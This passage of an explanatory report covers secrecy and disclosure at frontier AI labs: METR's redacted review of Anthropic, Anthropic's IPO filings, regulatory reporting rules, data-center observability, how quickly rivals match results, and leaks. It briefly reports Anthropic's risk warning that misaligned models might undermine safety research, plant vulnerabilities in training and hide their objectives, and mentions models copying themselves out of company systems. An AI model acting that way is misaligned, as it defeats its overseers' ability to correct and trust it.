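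Anthropic had the right to block this review or remove any part of it, and did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions. So readers learned that the hidden examples were unfavorable, but not what they were. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the examples, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

On October 15 Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and desks. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information.

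It used that right heavily in November, when the subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

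Readers can see that estimate but not most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

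These redactions matter because Anthropic has a warning threshold at about the same level. It has said that self-improving AI may start to become a concern when progress runs at double its rate before AI began to speed it up. In August the company said it had not reached that point, though with less confidence than before. METR saw the private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's own estimate ranges from well below double to well above it, so the disagreement is narrow. But it concerns the measurement that would show governments that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for either answer.

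## What must AI companies tell investors and regulators?

Anthropic was able to withhold most of METR's evidence about its research, but it must disclose its revenue. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law requires any company that does so to describe its finances, largest contracts and main risks. Regulators in California and Europe ask for other information, much of which never becomes public.

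### Why selling shares brings disclosure

For years, AI companies raised money without telling the public much. US law lets a company sell shares privately to wealthy people, funds and other companies, who can ask their own questions and agree to keep the answers confidential. Members of the public can't bargain for information like this, so a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling to them. The registration document, Form S-1, must contain audited accounts and anything else that a reasonable investor would probably think important. Investors can sue the company and its directors over a misleading S-1, so a figure in an S-1 deserves more trust than the same figure given in an interview.

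The SEC first privately reviews a draft of the S-1, the registration statement a company files to go public. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a draft. OpenAI announced its own a week later, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026). Private review only delays disclosure. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to large investors.

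Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and an amended version with third-quarter results on November 2. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter and report major events within days. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is also listed, but investors learn much less about DeepMind because Alphabet can include the lab's costs in the accounts of a far larger business.

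### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that an operating profit of $974 million still turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value.

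A rival or a foreign intelligence service would learn more from the company's future commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of it is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which is roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the total excludes. Anthropic had to publish a sum about 80 times larger than the $600 million or more (roughly $11 billion in today's money) that Groves hid from most of Congress in 1944, although Anthropic's commitments cover many years.

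The filings also give some idea of how much of the company's work AI now does. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) highlighted the share of code that Claude writes, which was more than 90% of contributions in September according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These numbers are easy to over-read, because a company can produce far more code without speeding up its discoveries nearly as much. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is a better guide to the effect on research, though much less certain.

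Anthropic was also open about its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A foreign government could therefore learn whether the company intends to automate its own research from a public document, without spying.

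Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry about who would command a superintelligence. A company that the seven co-founders control holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

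The warnings to investors in Anthropic's S-1 take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes one about the company's growing reliance on its own models for research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at hiding their objectives. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public learns of a similar danger only when a whistleblower goes to a newspaper. Lawyers write risk warnings broadly to protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning is evidence that it considers the problem possible, but not that it has found a case. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down quite a lot.

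### What investors do not learn

No securities rule requires a company to explain how it trains a model, which experiments failed or how its next model performs in internal tests. Investors mostly want to know whether the business will make money. The total size of Anthropic's computing commitments doesn't show how the company will divide that computing power between training new models and serving customers.

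Companies must attach copies of their most important contracts. Since 2019 they have not needed the SEC's permission to black out terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. They must mark each gap, and the SEC's staff can demand the full text.

Anthropic's S-1 may also omit a risk that bears directly on a national project, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, as long as it pays "just compensation", and Porcaro argues that the government might be able to take control of Anthropic for far less than the company's target value of $1.4 trillion. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing, however, so the gap may be narrower than Porcaro suggests.

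A company also cannot control what its suppliers tell their own investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI and competes directly with Anthropic, published an S-1 on May 20, 2026, five months before Anthropic did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, and that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* calls this Anthropic's largest known contract. SpaceX also told investors where it was training its next model, Grok 5. It had good reason to publicize the Anthropic deal, because its AI business had just lost $2.469 billion in a quarter, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) notes. Anthropic then confirmed the monthly figure.

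### How a listed company keeps classified work secret

A publicly traded company can work on state secrets. SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings. If a company omits information it would otherwise have to disclose, it files a statement from the relevant government department that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending.

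Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, is an example of how much shareholders can learn about classified work. In January 2025 it reported $1.7 billion of losses on classified programs for a single quarter. It attributed them to its aircraft and missile divisions but did not identify the products. In July it reported another $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program, along with losses on two helicopter programs. Its shares fell by about 11% that day, and within a week a shareholder had sued, alleging that the company had misled investors about its controls. Investors continued to own the company knowing roughly how much the classified programs had lost, but not what they were.

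This is close to the arrangement Aschenbrenner expects, in which the Defense Department might deal with the labs as it deals with Lockheed. It would hide the nature of the work well but do little to hide its scale. Lockheed's sales in 2024 were $71 billion, about as much as Anthropic has committed to spend in the next twelve months. If the government classified a large part of a frontier lab's work, shareholders would still see the money coming in and going out. They would also notice if the lab stopped selling its best models to the public, whereas Lockheed never sold its best products to the public.

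Listed companies must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of a leading model's weights almost certainly would be. The Attorney General can postpone the report for national security or public safety reasons, normally for up to 120 days in total, and the SEC can allow longer. A listed company would therefore need the Attorney General's help to keep a foreign state's theft of its model quiet, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

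### What regulators receive

Three laws deal specifically with the most capable models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows they pose no systemic risk |
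| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

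Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Release means making the model available to outsiders, so developers don't have to publish a report on an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2. Instead, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the law partly closes the gap that Kokotajlo worries about, but only for officials.

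Under California's definition of a reportable incident, a developer must tell the state about the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. A spy who quietly copied a model, as in *AI 2027*, might cause neither for years, so the theft could go unreported.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must not punish them for giving the state attorney general or federal authorities evidence of a specific and substantial danger. The protection does not cover employees in other roles or disclosures to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

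The EU AI Act gives regulators the most technical detail. Developers must document a model's design, number of weights, training data and training compute, and give the AI Office this documentation when it asks. OpenAI withheld nearly all of this information from its GPT-4 report. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which can be before training ends. The public receives only a summary of the training data, and officials must protect trade secrets in the rest.

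A voluntary code that accompanies the act calls for a report within five days if someone steals a model's weights or a model copies itself out of the company's systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused. It is less clear how far the act covers a model that a company uses only internally, because the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

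National security can limit all of these disclosures. SB 53 lets developers cut material from their published documents to protect national security, as long as they explain the cuts as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The EU act does not cover AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. An employee with a clearance who took classified evidence to California's attorney general would risk prosecution under federal law. A national project could therefore cut off most of the information regulators now receive, even if these laws stayed in force.

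### What a data center gives away

Secrecy rules do much less to hide data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the size of large ones from satellite images, construction permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch's analysts can estimate a building's computing power in megawatts by counting the cooling units on its roof or beside it. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the largest operating AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That would be enough for about 700,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that labs were buying in 2023, or fewer newer, faster ones.

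Regulatory filings often reveal a project before it is built. In the fall of 2024, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana regulators to let it build three gas-fired power plants for one large new customer. Several weeks later, Meta announced that it was building a giant data center there. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis with a thermal camera and counted 33 gas turbines running, although the company had applied for a permit for 15.

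Outsiders still cannot see what the chips are being used for. Without SpaceX's filing, anyone studying images of the two Colossus sites would naturally have assumed that xAI was using all the computing power there, when Anthropic was renting much of it. Epoch's coverage is also far from complete. When it launched its database of large sites in late 2025, it estimated that those sites held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A project spread across many smaller sites could escape notice more easily than one at a single giant site, but it would give spies more places to get in.

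The US government could put a data center on a military base and classify the permits, but foreign satellites would still photograph it. China has many satellites, and its analysts can count the cooling units in the photographs as well as Epoch's analysts can.

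## How quickly do rivals find the same things?

A lab could hide its weights and methods perfectly and still lose its lead, because a rival can reach the same result without stealing anything. Two labs with similar tools may have the same idea separately. When a lab announces a result, its competitors also learn that the work is worth attempting. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the leader's model. For most kinds of AI model, the lag between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it is now months.

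### A hypothesis that two labs refuted

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Computer scientists had found better algorithms, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplied the work by some fixed amount. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers then showed that if this is true, many other problems have no fast solution either.

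On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that does escape it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n), so for very large puzzles, the percentage increase in running time from adding one more variable shrinks toward zero. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). It said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's announcement cannot have prompted that discovery, though it may have affected when Anthropic published. A Russian news report, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), also describes the two results as independent.

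By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and a month later Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. All three could read the labs' papers first, so their speed shows how fast an idea spreads after publication but is little evidence of how soon they would have found it themselves.

OpenAI gave up nothing of commercial value by publishing. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

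Something similar had happened that summer, when two teams solved the same open problem in quantum encryption with help from AI. UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes how a doctoral student, Yao-Ting Lin, received a draft of one proof the same afternoon he heard about the other in a meeting. He put the two teams in touch.

Famous problems probably exaggerate how often rivals find the same things, because the labs choose their targets from the same short list. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had stumped mathematicians for 80 years. Two labs are less likely to try the same obscure training technique in the same month. If they did, neither would announce it, so nobody can count such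 coincidences. But labs also duplicate results that they keep partly quiet, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found separately. GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted almost four years, while Anthropic's unpublished algorithm for 3-SAT was exclusive for ten days at most.

### How DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1

Training methods matter more to the AI race than theorems do, and they are harder to copy because each attempt uses a lot of computing power. The best-documented case began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Its charts showed that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish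 the detailed method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the method. The company started with its existing model, V3, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. An early version's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from about 16% to 71% during training. Its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a stage of training on some worked examples before the main training. The paper also lists approaches that failed, which a rival would otherwise have to hire someone to learn. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight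 models*, R1 rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

DeepSeek did some of this work independently of OpenAI. It published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. On the same day as R1, Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model that it had trained in a similar way. Both companies might well have built their reasoning models without o1, but after the preview they knew that a large investment in the approach would be worthwhile.

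OpenAI had probably kept the idea to itself for much longer than four months. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to o1. If those later reports are right, OpenAI kept its lead for at least ten months while the method was secret and for about four months after announcing it. This suggests that the announcement itself revealed a lot to rivals, though it is only one case, and rivals also had better models to start from by 2025.

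### Training on a rival's answers

A company can distill a rival's model without having its weights or knowing how the rival trained it. Distillation works best when the model's answers include its reasoning, which is one reason for a lab to hide the reasoning.

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek said in a later, peer-reviewed version of its paper that it had not done so deliberately, and that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the matter. Distillation may not have been essential, since a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect within days, on a very small model and a number puzzle, for about $30.

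In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed complaint, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the exchanges came from MiniMax, and only about 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals. Even if the figures are correct, they do not measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

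Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did very well on many tests but far worse at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be part of the explanation. This would make sense if Claude and its American competitors refuse most requests for working attacks, since a company that copied their answers would have few such attacks to learn from.

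A lab can prevent distillation entirely by not letting outsiders use a model. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can collect answers from Model 2. A national project that kept its models private would have the same protection, but rivals could still make the same discoveries or respond to the news that a result was possible.

### How long the leader stays ahead

Epoch AI publishes the most systematic measurements of these lags. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. Epoch does not publish a lag between the leading closed models (those whose makers keep the weights private), but one can calculate it from Epoch's scores and release dates from August 2025 to May 2026.

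| Model | Released | First rival to score higher | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 weeks |
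| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | No generally available model by May 28 | At least 12 weeks |

The margins of error are wider than most of these leads, so several of the changes at the top may be ties. Release dates also depend on marketing, not just research. When OpenAI and Google released models two weeks apart, both were probably close to finishing at the same time. The table still gives a fair idea of how long a public lead lasts between the top American companies, usually less than four months and sometimes only a few weeks. It doesn't show what they had in private. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, may well have been the strongest model in the world for part of that spring.

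### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch measures the lag of open-weight models by finding the best one available on each day in a period and counting back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict reading K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out.

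Epoch AI's main estimate uses a more lenient standard to allow for noise in the scores. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that standard, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

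Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between countries looks much like the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which was released that April.

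Other estimates vary widely, even for a single model. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber skills to a four-month-old Anthropic model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it four to seven months behind on cyber skills, depending on task length. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

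The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, whose questions they can study. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch says its method may understate the gap for this reason. The shorter estimates are therefore less reliable, and half a year is a reasonable guess for the typical lag of the best open model.

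Percentage scores can be even more misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, but a gap of that size on a test could take weeks or many months to close.

Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller. Moonshot announced the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16 and planned to publish the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparison of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

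K3 was about a month behind the US frontier on general ability and further behind on cyber skills. CAISI had to estimate the cyber score from a single test of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Even on the tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35, though it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Three months earlier, CAISI had placed another leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, so the measured gap depends heavily on which company has just released a model.

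There are more open-weight competitors now, and some are American or European. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo, also with open weights, on December 1. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and has more chips than Moonshot, a Chinese startup, is ever likely to buy, so Ergo's losses to Kimi are evidence that spending alone does not produce a leading model.

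An older model can still be dangerous. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identified Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model on cyber skills. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

### Could the leads get longer?

One reason to expect longer leads is the cost of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A company with fewer chips has to train smaller models and run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly which ideas work. As the leaders' budgets grow, fewer companies will be able to keep up. But Zhipu was already at this disadvantage when it produced GLM-5.2,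 which trailed the leaders by months instead of years. Easy access to other people's discoveries has so far made up for much of the difference in chips.

The other reason is that AI now does part of the research. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gains more speed from this than its competitors do. If the best model makes the best researcher, a small lead grows. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate suggests that something like this has begun, at least at one company.

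The lags that Epoch and others measure would be slow to show it, though, because each lag is the time since the leader reached the rival's current level. Suppose a rival is six months behind and moving at the same speed as the leader, and then the leader alone becomes 50% faster. A year later, the rival has reached a level that the leader passed eight months before, so the measured lag has grown by only two months. But the rival would now need a year at its own pace to reach the leader's current level, twice as long as when the leader sped up.

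That calculation assumes the rival gets no faster, which is unlikely. Rivals can pay for the leader's released models or download open ones, and use them for their own research. The leader could prevent some of this by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals would then have to do their research with weaker models and could not distill the best one.

The measurements so far show different trends. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open models rose from three months to four, a small change that partly reflects differences in the periods and test results used. AISI found that the gap on cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Neither trend rules out a widening lead among unreleased models, which the measurements cannot cover.

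*AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind and that China is about six months behind. The figure for China has held up well. Epoch's average lag is seven months, and most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight, with Kimi K3 as the main exception. The range for American competitors looks too long for released models, since the longest completed wait for a rival to catch up in Epoch's scores was 15 weeks. It could still be right for models that the labs keep private. A company that is two weeks ahead in public might be several months ahead in private, and only its own staff, a few outside reviewers and perhaps some spies would know.

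## How do leaks happen, and what do they give away?

Most leaks from AI companies have been news about models they later announced. Details of how they train models leak less often, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Information gets out when employees talk, companies publish files by mistake, people with authorized copies of a model pass them on, thieves take documents, or researchers resign and explain why.

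### Employees who talk

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, two people told Reuters about an unannounced project called Q*, which could reportedly ace basic mathematics tests. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) describes a letter in which several researchers warned the board of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters could not review the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. But the project was real. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it to staff in an internal email after Reuters got in touch. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak".

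Rivals learned from the leak that OpenAI was excited about a model that could do school mathematics, but not how it worked, and none of them released a comparable model before OpenAI previewed o1 almost ten months later. In July 2024 Reuters published a useful hint about the method. One of its sources compared the work to a technique that Stanford researchers had published in 2022, in which a model trains on its own attempts that reached the right answer. But by then DeepSeek had already published the algorithm it would use for its own reasoning model, R1.

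The most detailed leak about a leading model concerned GPT-4. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, published what it said were details OpenAI had left out of its technical report. It said GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights, divided among 16 sub-networks of which only a few work on any one word, and cost about $63 million to train. OpenAI has never confirmed the figures. If they are right, competitors learned the scale and basic layout of the world's best model eleven months after it finished training. But no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, so this information was far from enough to build a comparable model quickly.

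Some employees share information with outside specialists instead of reporters. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security measures after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Two months after he was fired, he published much the same forecast in *Situational Awareness*.

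OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in the fall of 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's statement that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not disclose what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether a competitor could have used it. Safety staff may want outside experts to check a worrying result, which gives them an unusual reason to share information, as OpenBrain's leaders fear in *AI 2027*.

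### Files published by mistake

Anthropic accidentally revealed its model Claude Mythos in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who searched for them. The software that ran the blog made files public unless staff changed a setting. One file was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called Mythos by far the most powerful model it had developed and said it planned to give defenders of software early access. Another gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the files and confirmed that it was testing the model.

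The drafts revealed a capability and the plan for releasing it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month when the drafts leaked, and the leak gave rivals only twelve days' notice before the company announced it.

Another, more technical mistake came to light on March 31. Anthropic had released a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code ran to more than 512,000 lines and that developers copied it over 40,000 times before Anthropic could remove it.

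The leaked code contained the harness, which is the software around a model that tells it how to use other tools and limits what it may do, but not the model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explains that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. The code also contained further evidence of the coming model. A similar accident had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

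A rival can immediately use the know-how in the harness, but that know-how is about building a product, not training a model. It may also have been worth less than it seemed, since OpenAI and Google had published the code of their own comparable tools in 2025, apparently without fear of losing customers.

### Weights that escaped

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect, and within two weeks hobbyists had a small version running on laptops.

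The LLaMA leak exposed only the model's weights, because Meta had already described the training method in a paper. Established competitors gained little, since OpenAI and Google had better models and Meta's license did not allow commercial use. Small developers gained a lot, and Meta may have too. In an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023, an engineer argued that Google had no lasting advantage over free models, and that Meta had come out ahead because unpaid outsiders were improving its model. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for free and allowed most commercial uses.

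In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had trained in 2023, starting from Llama 2. Mensch did not seem very upset and hinted that whoever posted it might credit the company. Four weeks later, Mistral released a stronger model and kept its weights private.

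In both cases the company had given copies to outsiders, one of whom passed a copy on. Customers of GPT or Claude never receive a copy of the model, but a model kept on a company's own computers can still be stolen. In October 2022 a thief took the image-generating models and source code of NovelAI, a small company, days after it launched the product, and the files soon spread online. NovelAI was much smaller than a frontier lab and presumably could not spend as much on security.

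### Theft

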